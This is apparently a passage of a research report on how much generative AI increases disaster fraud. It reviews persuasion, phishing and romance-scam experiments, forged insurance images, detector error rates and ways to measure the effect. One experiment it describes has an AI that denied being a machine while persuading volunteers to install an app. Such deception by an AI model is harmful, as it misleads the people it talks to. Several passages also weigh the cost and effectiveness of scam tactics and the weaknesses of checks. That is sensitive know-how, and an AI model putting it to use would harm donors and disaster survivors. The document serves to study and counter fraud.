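*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a fake disaster appeal. The experiment compared how well AI and professional fundraisers raised money for a real charity. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered the top performers prizes of up to £1,000.

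The researchers recruited and paid participants online, and each participant had one text conversation. Software matched them at random with a canvasser, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI that talked about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The fundraising conversations typically lasted ten minutes, and afterwards participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

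| Comparison | Extra donation per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers against control | 6.4p | 0.0p to 12.8p |
| AI against control | 17.2p | 11.3p to 23.1p |
| AI against canvassers | 10.8p | 6.4p to 15.1p |

These are the results as published in June 2026. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from dividing the AI's 17.2p increase over the control group by the canvassers' 6.4p increase, so it doesn't compare total donations. If the control group gave 40p on average (an invented figure), the canvassers would have collected 46.4p per person and the AI 57.2p, which is 23 percent more. The ratio is also imprecise because the canvassers' interval starts at zero, while the AI's 10.8p lead over them is more certain.

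AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers. Nobody could give more than £1, so the extra donors account for at most 6p of the 10.8p, and the rest came from larger gifts. Larger gifts would help a fraud crew even if its bank accounts could take only a few payments before they closed.

The researchers tried to contact everyone again in September 2026 and offered a new £1 bonus. About four and a half months after the conversations, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. That would hardly matter to a scammer who collects the money immediately, but it suggests that one conversation does not turn someone into a long-term donor.

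The gain was smaller in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), where AI models asked British adults to support campaign groups. In the first of two experiments, with 8,000 responses, a conversation raised donations by 8p, or 4.9 percent of the available bonus. The models, causes, instructions and sums all differed from those in the Save the Children experiment, and there was no comparison with human persuaders. Still, the two results show how much the effect of an AI conversation can vary.

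### Short appeals

A fake charity with a donation page may have only a few sentences to persuade anyone. In separate experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that length and speed mattered. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

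Donations may work differently. In the petition experiments, the prompt instructing models to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The Save the Children experiment did not slow down the AI, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain in a short text.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals of up to 280 characters. Each participant saw six posts, one for each of six real cancer charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. In the first experiment, 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote the other half. The 658 participants gave an average of 14.2 percent of the bonus to each AI post and 12.7 percent to each human post. In the second experiment, the human posts came from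 164 ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes for the best appeals. The 642 participants gave an average of 13.3 percent to each AI post and 10.5 percent to each human post.

AI posts collected about 12 percent more than human posts in one experiment and 27 percent more in the other. Because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, the experiments measured how people divided a donation, not whether AI made them give more. Someone who has already decided to help flood victims faces a similar choice between appeals. For a donation page, a gain of this size is a better guess than the near tripling after a ten-minute conversation.

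### Phishing

Experiments on phishing have compared AI with both crude and skilled human writing, but they measured clicks, not payments. The first row of the table comes from *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which the skilled writers followed a set of rules for exploiting people's mental shortcuts. The second row is the study that Schneier described, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first published as a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The third is the experiment with 7,700 people, which the researchers ran as part of a university's security training.

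| Experiment | People | Generic message | AI message | Skilled human message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* | 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The small studies probably overstate how often people click. Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities with flyers and a $5 reward and told them to expect marketing emails. Each group had about 25 people, so the 54 percent figure has a margin of error of around 20 points. The comparison also favoured the AI in one respect, because it wrote each person a separate email based on a researched profile, while the experts sent one email to their whole group.

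In the largest experiment, generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model had written them. Emails did better when they included personal details, which the AI found and used at a cost of about three cents an email. The experiment tested only models that could run on the researchers' own machines, so stronger models might have done better.

Uplift therefore depends on what a scammer would have done without AI. A scammer who used to send everyone the same email would get about two and a half times as many clicks with AI. A scammer who used to write each email by hand would get a lower click rate but could send far more emails. In a hypothetical example, a person who writes 20 personal emails a day gets about 5 clicks at the human rate, while 1,000 AI emails get 100 clicks for about $30.

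Scammers who pose as relief officials often send text messages, but the evidence on these is more limited. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged personalized texts that GPT-4 or students had written for them. They said they would click on 28 percent of GPT-4's messages and 21 percent of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

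### Building trust over a week

Romance scammers spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them forced to do so in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money.

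The researchers then tested whether software could build trust in the same way. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, both of whom they believed to be human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI that made typing errors, paused before answering and denied being a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of them and the human 18 percent, a difference of about six people. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

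The sample was very small and came mostly from a university. Volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which scammers cannot require of their targets. The two partners recommended different apps, so some of the gap may reflect the apps. The human partners also had less practice than professional scammers. One survivor of a scam compound described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented their canvassers from doing this to keep AI text out of the human conversations. Both experiments may therefore make human scammers look slower or less skilled than they are.

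Few disaster scams need a week of friendly conversation, though a false insurance adjuster might, since he has to win over a client before he can handle the claim. For fake charities and impostors, the more useful finding is that software can keep up a convincing conversation for days. That would ease the shortage of staff even if the software persuaded no better than a person.

### Why the starting rate matters

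A percentage gain is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of people who would have paid anyway. Among 1,000 people, doubling the rate adds 10 payers if the base rate is 1 percent and 300 if it is 30 percent.

A payment rate of 80 percent cannot double, so a constant multiplier cannot be right at every base rate. One alternative is to assume that AI doubles the odds, meaning the number of people who pay for each person who does not. At a 30 percent base rate, the odds are 30 to 70. Doubling them gives 60 to 70, or a payment rate of about 46 percent.

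| Share who pay without AI | Extra payers per 1,000 if the share doubles | Extra payers per 1,000 if the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 300 | 162 |
| 80% | Impossible | 89 |

Persuasion adds the most payers among people who are interested but undecided. People who have already replied to a scam message are more likely to be in that group than the thousands who received the first message.

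A disaster also changes the base rate, the share of recipients who would pay without AI. Suppose a mass appeal for flood victims normally gets 0.5 percent of recipients to pay, but 2 percent in the week after a major flood. If AI raises each rate by a quarter, it adds 1.25 payers per 1,000 recipients in normal times and 5 after the flood. The ratio of payers with AI to payers without it is 1.25 in both cases, but AI adds four times as many victims after the flood.

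### Whether the results carry over to disasters

Unlike the participants in these experiments, many disaster donors have seen the damage on the news and want to help before they read any appeal. AI could therefore have little to add, although in the petition experiments, conversations changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause and opinions mainly among people who did not. Motivated donors may thus be easier to move to action than indifferent ones. Someone who was certain to give could still give more, or give to a fake charity instead of a real one.

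Attention is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. Participants were paid for their time, whereas a donor scrolling through appeals can leave after one sentence. The paper on the petition experiments suggests that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck for AI persuasion. If so, AI's lead over professional canvassers applies only to donors who start a conversation, and visitors to a page with a payment button may never start one.

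The sums were also far smaller than in some real frauds. Participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received, which was £1 in the Save the Children experiment and no more than a few pounds in the petition experiments. Donors to AirKatrina, the fake relief flights of 2005, gave hundreds of dollars each on average. People may be more careful with their own money than with a bonus, though a real emergency can make a large gift seem reasonable.

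Survivors differ from donors in that those who have applied for aid already want to hear from FEMA, so looking official matters more to an impostor than being persuasive. Experiments from before generative AI, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), support this. In an analysis of nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body, signs of authority raised click rates more than urgency did. In another experiment, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,225 American undergraduates, and 37.3 percent clicked on one that threatened their course registration, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across all the emails.

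The registration email worked because nearly every student had something to lose. After a hurricane, a text reading "your aid application is incomplete" has the same advantage with thousands of applicants, and the sender doesn't need to research any of them. AI personalization would then add less than it did in the university experiment, where recipients of the generic email faced no shared emergency. AI could still help an impostor answer a suspicious survivor's questions by text. All of the experiments used written messages, so they provide weaker evidence about phone calls.

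Contractor fraud resembles the laboratory experiments even less. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the target already knows and trusts. Most victims in the New Orleans survey had found their contractor through someone they knew and trusted, and a chatbot can't easily replace that kind of recommendation.

### Crude appeals already worked

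A sceptic could argue that fraudsters never needed to be more persuasive. AirKatrina succeeded within two days, and impostors were collecting survivors' bank details long before ChatGPT. If simple stories already persuaded most people who were willing to pay, AI could persuade few more.

Successful frauds can't show whether AI makes people more likely to pay, because they show how many people paid but not how many saw the appeal and didn't. If 100 people had heard the AirKatrina story, its 48 donors would be nearly half of them. If 5,000 had heard it, the donors would be about 1 percent, and a better appeal could have persuaded many more. Court cases also leave out the crude appeals that raised nothing, so they make old methods look more effective than they were.

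The missing number is the share of people reached by fraudulent appeals who paid. Crowdfunding companies could calculate it for pages they have removed as fraudulent, since they can count both visitors and donations. Dividing it by the share for genuine pages about the same disaster would allow for differences in public sympathy. This ratio should be higher in 2026 than in 2019 if AI has made fake appeals more persuasive, and about the same if crude appeals were already good enough. The comparison would miss fraudulent pages that nobody has detected, which may be the most convincing ones.

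After the next major disaster, a real charity could run a cleaner test by sending some supporters an appeal written by its staff, sending others one written by AI, and offering a third group a conversation with AI. The participants would be motivated donors spending their own money. If the staff's appeal brought gifts from 1 percent of recipients, the charity would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 2 percent. Detecting a rise to 1.2 percent, which is closer to what Caffier and colleagues found for short posts, would take about 43,000 per group. The trial would measure honest persuasion, but a scammer also has to overcome the suspicion that the charity is fake.

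The best evidence on impostors would come from the records of call centres that police have raided. These could show how many survivors each worker or program contacted, how many replied and how many paid. If software and people had worked through similar lists of survivors after the same storm, investigators could compare their success rates directly.

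## Forged documents and fake images

Fraudsters may need fake images or documents as well as persuasive words. An insurer may ask for a photograph of the damage, a donor may want to see the victims, and a survivor may ask a caller to prove that he works for FEMA. Generative AI can fake all of this evidence, but how much it adds depends on how hard the evidence was to forge before and on who checks it.

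| Use | What forging took before AI | What AI makes cheaper | Check it has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a claim | Someone else's photograph, an editing program, a home-made bill | Damage added to a photograph of the claimant's own home, tidy invoices | A claims handler, a search for reused images, sometimes a visit |
| Appeal to donors | A stolen photograph or a copied fundraising page | A scene with no earlier copy online, a polished website | The donor, the crowdfunding company, the payment company |
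| Posing as an official | A name, a badge or a uniform | The voice or moving image of a particular person | The survivor, who can call the agency back |

### Evidence for a claim

Before generative AI, the easiest way to fake a damage photograph was to use someone else's. *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) cites Zurich UK's head of claims fraud, who described people finding pictures of written-off cars on salvage websites and changing the registration number. The report reviews published figures from 18 insurance markets and was produced by VentaVid, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. It also describes an appraiser who used one photograph in 170 claims over two years, on which insurers paid more than $1 million.

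An insurer can search for a stolen picture online or among old claims, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find. Software can also add a collapsed ceiling to a claimant's photograph of their own kitchen, so the room, address and date are genuine and only the damage is false.

Insurers depend more on photographs than they used to. According to VentaVid, an appraiser who visits each car completes three or four inspections a day, while one who works from photographs can do 15 to 20. By 2017 Allstate, a large American insurer, was assessing about half of all drivable cars from customers' pictures. In a 2026 study of 5,093 people with property claims, 49 percent had sent their photographs through a digital channel. An adjuster who visits a flooded house can see that the damage is in that house on that day, which a digital file alone does not establish. Because the change began before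 image generators, part of any later rise in photo fraud could come from insurers accepting more photographs.

The published cases of AI-made claim evidence mostly concern everyday losses. German insurers reported generated X-rays for a pet insurance claim and generated photographs of damaged cars, and a Norwegian insurer received a picture of a pair of glasses with three arms. One of the cases closest to a disaster claim is a Belgian photograph of water damage that showed an extra window. Insurers can only publish the fakes they catch, so better forgeries may be missing from these examples.

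### How often insurers find manipulated images

VentaVid found no published figure from any insurer, regulator or trade body in the 18 markets for the share of claim photographs that are AI-generated or digitally manipulated. The available counts are narrower.

| Count | Denominator | Who counted | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% were duplicates (2023) | 768,000 claim images | Verisk, which sells image checks to insurers | Edited and AI-made images |
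| 0.5% were duplicates (2026) | Images in Verisk's network, number not given | Verisk | Edited and AI-made images |
| 5% involved manipulated receipts or images (2022) | Claims that Swedish insurers rejected | Larmtjänst, a Swedish insurance industry body | Fakes in claims that insurers paid |

The Swedish figure is the most useful baseline because it covers a year when image generators had only just reached the public. It is a share of rejected claims, not of all claims. If insurers rejected 2 percent of claims (an invented figure), the manipulated ones they caught would be 0.1 percent of the total. Repeating the count for 2026 would show whether insurers catch more forgeries, though an increase could come from better checks as well as from more forgery.

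Verisk's 2023 study linked 1,967 duplicate images to 1,475 claims with about $5.3 million in payments, or roughly $3,600 a claim. If fraudsters switched from reusing photographs to generating new ones, the duplicate rate would fall even if fraud stayed the same or rose. The apparent rise from 0.26 to 0.5 percent is not reliable evidence of a trend either, because the first figure comes from a sample and the second from a whole network.

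The largest percentages come from parties with something to sell or do not measure AI use. The National Insurance Crime Bureau's *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* cites a one-year increase of 300 percent in doctored claims photographs at a major British insurer as evidence of a surge in AI-assisted claims. VentaVid traced a widely quoted 300 percent figure to Allianz UK, which had compared 2021/22 with 2022/23 and counted genuine photographs, videos and documents altered with ordinary editing apps. Allianz gave no case numbers, so the rise could have been from 5 cases to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

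An estimate that 20 to 30 percent of insurance claims contain AI-altered media has even less support. VentaVid traced it to two blog posts that credited a fraud-detection vendor, Shift Technology, whose original publication is no longer available.

Brian Long, chief executive of the security company Adaptive Security, told PropertyCasualty360 that the United States had more than 105,000 deepfake attacks in a year, 17 times as many as the year before. He also said that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 3,000 percent, or to over 31 times the earlier number. The two figures may be based on different things, and he gave no method for either.

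Insurers' fraud totals are of little use for measuring AI's effect because they combine all kinds of fraud. Aviva (2026) reported a record 18,400-plus suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but the total included the Direct Line brands for the first time. Outside those brands, over seven in ten of the fraudulent claims it detected concerned cars. Aviva describes a "growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents but does not say how many. Fraud in its home insurance business rose 15 percent and often involved customers exaggerating real losses. Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from £50.9 million in 2024. Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports that Admiral links the rise to exaggerated claims, which people can make with or without AI.

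Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026) reports a survey in which 36 percent of American consumers said they would consider altering a claim image or document. Among insurers, 98 percent agreed that AI editing tools were increasing fraud. These are opinions, and Verisk benefits if insurers worry. Still, the answers suggest that ordinary policyholders could be a source of uplift, since someone who would never have learned to use an editing program can now ask an app to make a ceiling stain larger.

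### Appeals to donors

The best-known AI image in a disaster appeal came after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. It showed a firefighter holding a small child among collapsed buildings. According to the BBC's *Scammers profit from Turkey-Syria earthquake*, one Twitter account posted it eight times in 12 hours with links to cryptocurrency wallets. One of the wallets had appeared in scam posts in 2018. The account holder denied running a scam but had not sent the BBC proof of identity or receipts. Nobody has reported how much the appeal raised.

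The scammer used the old method of taking a picture from the internet, which required no knowledge of image generation. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-generated fake images used... Earthquake 'donation scams' rampant on SNS*, a Greek fire officer, Panagiotis Kotridis, had made the image with the image generator Midjourney to support colleagues sent to Turkey, and others took it. Many people shared it to praise rescuers, according to Loka, a fact-checker. A real rescue photograph might have worked as well, without the visible error in the generated image, a hand with six fingers.

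The BBC also found an account called @TurkeyRelief that had received $900 through PayPal. The page's creator had given $500 of that, apparently to make the fundraiser look genuine, so other people had given at most $400 by then. The BBC mentions no AI in this case. On TikTok, livestreamers asked for gifts while showing looped footage and old photographs, including one of a child that someone had posted in 2018 about a different conflict.

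Fraudsters also relied heavily on copying after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. BforeAI, a security company, found at least eight fake GoFundMe fundraisers that used old images from unrelated events, according to Security Boulevard's *California Wildfires Spark Phishing Scams Exploiting Chaos* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Is that GoFundMe account legit?* (2025) describes a victim who found a copy of her fundraising page with her exact details and a slightly different web address. GoFundMe took the copy down within 24 hours. AARP's *Make Sure Your Donations to Assist California's Wildfire Victims* reports that a woman carrying baby items told a shopper she had lost her home, and the shopper agreed to pay for them.

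The image search that the FBI recommends to donors can expose a stolen picture, but it finds nothing if the picture is newly generated, and a donor might take the empty result as a sign that the appeal is genuine. An image cannot prove who controls the money, however, so a convincing photograph alone should not get a campaign onto a list like GoFundMe's page of verified fundraisers for the Los Angeles fires.

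AI can also help scammers build fake relief websites, but counts of new sites alone cannot show how much. SC Media's *New websites referencing Venezuela earthquake pose online risks* (2026) reports that WhoisXML API, a company that tracks web addresses, found 212 new addresses mentioning the Venezuelan earthquake in the five days from June 24, 2026. Some of the sites asked for cryptocurrency. The owners of 93 percent of the addresses had hidden their details, but many honest owners do the same, and many of the sites may have belonged to real organizations. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the country's Office of the Prime Minister published *Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team Issues Urgent Warning*, which lists eight suspicious addresses. All eight sites were still under development, and the notice mentions neither AI nor losses. Fraudsters were registering similar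 names after Katrina, so a researcher would need counts from comparable disasters before 2022 to estimate what AI has added.

Of GAO's five examples of scam enforcement, only the case of the fake state emergency websites involves AI, and GAO names neither the state nor the disaster. The attorney general's staff did not know whether anyone had donated, so donations can't be ruled out. The AI image of the Vice President probably contributed little, since genuine photographs are free and the copy of the state's own site was more deceptive. A scammer could make that copy without AI by saving the site's pages. An AI image would help more if it showed something that had never happened, such as the Vice President handing out aid beside the survivors named in the appeal.

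Warnings about AI charity scams have been much more common than documented losses. As Hurricane Melissa approached, the Better Business Bureau of Central Florida warned that scammers were using AI to fabricate images, videos and posts. FOX 35 Orlando's *BBB warns of AI-powered charity scams in wake of Hurricane Melissa* (2025) said it was unclear whether any such scam about Melissa had appeared. The Miami Herald reported a similar warning from the US State Department. Repeated warnings can make a threat look established even when they describe only what scammers could do.

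### Images that drew attention

Most of the AI disaster images that journalists have documented did not come with a request for money. During the Los Angeles fires, pictures of the Hollywood sign in flames spread widely, and the security company McAfee identified them as AI-generated, according to Marketplace's *Donors need protection too as wildfire misinformation and scams emerge* (2025). The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reported that the news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos during the hurricane, most with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Fake clips of the storm drew millions of views, according to PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025).

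AI-generated images also circulated after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026. One showed a baby supposedly rescued after 12 days under rubble. *Es falsa la imagen de un bebé rescatado tras 12 días* (Colos, 2026) found no evidence of the rescue. Another showed a named hotel partly collapsed. *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial* (Sanchez Bustamante, 2026) reports that the hotel's representatives denied any damage.

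Attention can still be worth money, and Chinese officials said that people made fake flood and storm videos to gain followers, according to Haberler's *Çin'de sahte AI felaket videoları endişesi* (2026), a Turkish news report. But viewers pay nothing to watch these videos, so the videos count as disaster fraud only if someone uses them to collect gifts or donations. The Kotridis image shows how easily that can happen, since anyone can reuse a picture that someone made out of sympathy. It would be useful to know the share of viral fakes that scammers later attach to a payment link. Researchers could estimate it by searching for copies of a fixed list of fakes a month after each disaster.

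Fakes might also reduce fraud by making people suspicious. During Hurricane Melissa, some viewers doubted genuine footage from the US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters, according to The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*. Donors who distrust every picture will fall for fewer fake appeals, but they may also give less to real charities.

### False officials

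Posing as an official has never required much forgery. GAO repeats official advice that scammers can easily fake titles and uniforms, and a scammer on the phone needs neither. Newsroom Panama's *Panama Governor's Office Denounces Fraudulent Requests* (2026) reports that after an earthquake in Panama on October 9, 2026, people asked for donations in the name of the provincial governor, Mayín Correa. The article does not mention AI, and a plain text message with her name would have been enough. Mon News' *Rise in Online Donation Scams Exploiting Earthquake Relief Efforts* describes scammers on social media who posed as charities, celebrities and volunteers, often using real images from the affected areas.

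Voice and video cloning should add most when the target already knows the person being impersonated. Survivors don't know what a FEMA inspector should sound like, so a fraudster can pose as one without imitating a particular voice. The familiar voice of a prime minister, film star or cousin was hard to imitate before cheap cloning. After Hurricane Melissa, the Jamaica Observer (2025) cautioned readers by recalling a 2025 Jamaican police warning about a deepfake video, in the style of a real newscast, of the businessman Adam Stewart endorsing a fake investment fund. That was not a disaster scam, but a fraudster could make the same kind of video about hurricane relief at no greater cost.

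The best checks do not depend on how the official looks or sounds. Jamaica's government told donors to confirm that a website's address ended in .gov.jm, and GAO advises survivors to contact the agency themselves. A cloned voice does not get past either check, so it works only when people skip them. They may do this more often after a storm, when telephone lines are busy and survivors fear missing a payment.

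### How reliable detectors are

People are poor at spotting altered damage photographs. In *Accidents that never happened*, a study for the consultancy Milliman, Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) found that even experienced professionals were right only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Commercial detectors gave mixed results. Checks on metadata, the hidden record of when and how a file was made, were easy to evade. The study used photographs of damaged cars, and photographs of flooded rooms could be easier or harder to judge.

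A detector's score can also mislead researchers who are measuring what AI adds to fraud. One tool rated a video of two Venezuelan towers crashing into each other 98.6 percent likely to be AI-generated, but Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Two Towers Crashing Into Each Other During Venezuela Earthquakes*, thought it looked like a physics simulation or other computer graphics. If so, the video is still fake, but it isn't evidence of uplift, because an animator could have made it before 2022. A detector might also flag an honest claim, since a claimant may use an AI app to brighten a dark photograph of real damage.

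Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs after a storm and 1 percent are fake. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine photographs will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct.

The insurer can estimate the true share of fakes, $p$, from the share of photographs flagged, $g$, if it knows the detector's catch rate $c$ and false alarm rate $a$:

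$$p = \frac{g - a}{c - a}.$$

In the example, $g$ is 5.85 percent, and the formula gives the correct answer of 1 percent. But suppose the vendor had measured a false alarm rate of 4 percent on clean test pictures, while the rate on survivors' dark, blurred photographs is 5 percent. The insurer would then estimate the share of fakes at about 2.2 percent, more than twice the true figure. A detector therefore needs testing on genuine photographs from the same kind of disaster, ideally taken before 2022, when few could have involved AI.

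Checks outside the image are often simpler. The hotel in Venezuela only had to confirm that it was standing. For insurance claims, *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists several options. Insurers can ask for photographs from different angles with an object to show scale, demand original files, send someone to the property, or hold a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. A live call or a visit is harder to defeat than a request for original files, which still relies on metadata.

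### Whether forgery was ever the limit

After Katrina, FEMA asked for so little proof that forging documents was not the main obstacle to fraud. In 2008, a home-made utility bill was enough to help one of GAO's test applications get through, so better forgeries would probably have made little difference then either.

Stricter checks could change how much AI forgeries add to disaster fraud. In an invented example, fraudsters submit 1,000 false claims, of which 300 would pass an agency's identity and address checks. The agency then requires a document, and home-made forgeries of it pass 20 percent of the time and AI forgeries 80 percent. The agency might also add a home visit, which stops nine in ten of the remaining claims.

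| Rules | False claims paid, home-made forgeries | False claims paid, AI forgeries | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document required | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Document required | 60 | 240 | 180 |
| Document and home visit | 6 | 24 | 18 |

When claims require a document, the difficulty of forging one limits fraud, so AI quadruples the number of false claims paid. The total is still lower than without the document rule, at 240 rather than 300. An analyst who compared fraud without the rule before AI to fraud with the rule after AI would see a 20 percent fall and might conclude that AI had made no difference. With home visits, AI still quadruples the number of false claims paid, but adds only 18. The example assumes that fraudsters keep making 1,000 attempts, and easier forgery might lead them to make more.

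FEMA could face this choice over insurance, where it has relied on applicants' own statements. If it began requiring a letter from an insurer confirming that an applicant had no coverage, dishonest applicants would have a reason to forge one. Checking insurers' records directly would make fraud much harder, because the applicant would never handle the evidence.

Tighter rules also hurt honest survivors, who may have lost their papers in the flood they are claiming for. Debevoise cautions insurers against delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims while trying to catch fakes. A relief agency that rejected 2 percent of 100,000 genuine applicants to stop 240 false claims would turn away 2,000 people in need, more than eight for each false claim it stopped.

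## Study designs that could separate AI uplift from other changes

The simplest way to look for AI in fraud is to count the complaints that mention it. IC3 began doing this in 2025 with an "AI Related" label. The FBI reports that the label applied to 22,364 of that year's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 percent) and to $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4.3 percent).

### What IC3's AI label measures

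The label means that a person's report refers to artificial intelligence. The FBI does not describe any test of the messages, images or recordings. The label could therefore cover a cloned voice, a victim's guess that an email was machine-written, or a fake investment in an AI company, sold by a human over the telephone.

Investment scams account for 71 percent of the labelled losses. The label is less common in most of the crime types closest to disaster fraud.

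| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | With the AI label | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Charity | 662 | 19 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Real estate, including rentals | 12,368 | 115 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

These shares may be too low. The AI-related complaints in the FBI's breakdown by crime type add up to only 13,496, so about 40 percent of the 22,364 are missing from it, compared with 24 percent of all complaints. The FBI does not explain the gap, which is odd because its definitions allow the AI label only after someone has chosen a crime type.

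The 2.2 percent figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on uplift. Victims often cannot tell that a scammer used AI, so the figure misses some cases, and it includes others where victims mistakenly suspected AI. Even a perfect count would measure AI use, not uplift.

The same number of labeled complaints, say 22 of 1,000, can occur with very different amounts of uplift. If AI played a part in only 17 of the 1,000, and all 17 frauds would have happened anyway, uplift is zero. If AI played a part in 300, most of them unnoticed, and half of those frauds would not have happened without it, uplift is 150 frauds.

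The FBI notes that $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses was AI-related, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not prove it, since the other losses could come from scams that used no AI.

IC3 also did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there are no earlier figures to compare. If the share rises in 2026, scammers may be using AI more, or victims may have heard more about it. Applying IC3's criteria to complaints from 2019 would at least show how often the label appears by mistake, because nearly every match would be a false alarm for generative AI. Sundriyal and colleagues found AI vocabulary on the fraud forum Dread as early as April 2018, and 7.5 percent of their matches, about 83 posts and comments, came before ChatGPT.

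### Before-and-after series

A before-and-after study fits a trend to the period before a tool's release, extends the trend, and treats any departure from it as the tool's effect. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for ChatGPT with two sets of data. One contained 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams on the website Chainabuse from January 2021 to October 2023. The other contained 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity from January 2022 to October 2023. For each week $t$ they fitted

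$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

$Y_t$ is the number of reports, $T_t$ counts the weeks since the data began, $D_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, $P_t$ counts the weeks since the release, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump and $\beta_3$ a change in the slope.

Cryptocurrency scam reports jumped by about 722 a week (95 percent confidence interval 416 to 1,028), to about 76 percent above the roughly 950 a week that the earlier trend predicted. Reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, to about 24 percent above the trend.

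These jumps measure the effect of AI only if nothing else changed the number of reports at about the same time. Chainabuse opened only in May 2022, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022), so the number of reports would probably have grown as people heard of the site. The data also start 16 months before the site opened, so the early reports must have come from an older collection or from people describing past scams. Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin and still found a jump, but the price is a poor measure of a website's growth. They note that a comparison series would help rule out other explanations, but neither of their models has one.

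The speed of the jump is also hard to explain, because criminals would have had to start using ChatGPT almost immediately, whereas the ordinary consumers Liang and colleagues studied took three or four months. A model that allows only one break will also place it on the chosen date even if the real change came weeks earlier or later.

Researchers can test a statistical model by rerunning it with dates on which nothing should have happened. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used a version of this check. Its initial set of seven AI model releases included GPT-1 and GPT-2, and the early models served as controls because few people had used them. If scam reports also appear to jump when GPT-2 came out, the statistical model is picking up something other than AI. The headline study also shows the risk of testing many outcomes. It tested 175 headline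 features against two release dates, and about 17 of those 350 regressions would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

Testing a false date cannot separate AI's effect from that of another cause that arrives at the same time. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages shared on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask for a reply instead of a click. Consumer chatbots spread in those years, but so did phishing kits, ready-made packages for sending scam messages and building the websites behind them, so the timing fits both explanations.

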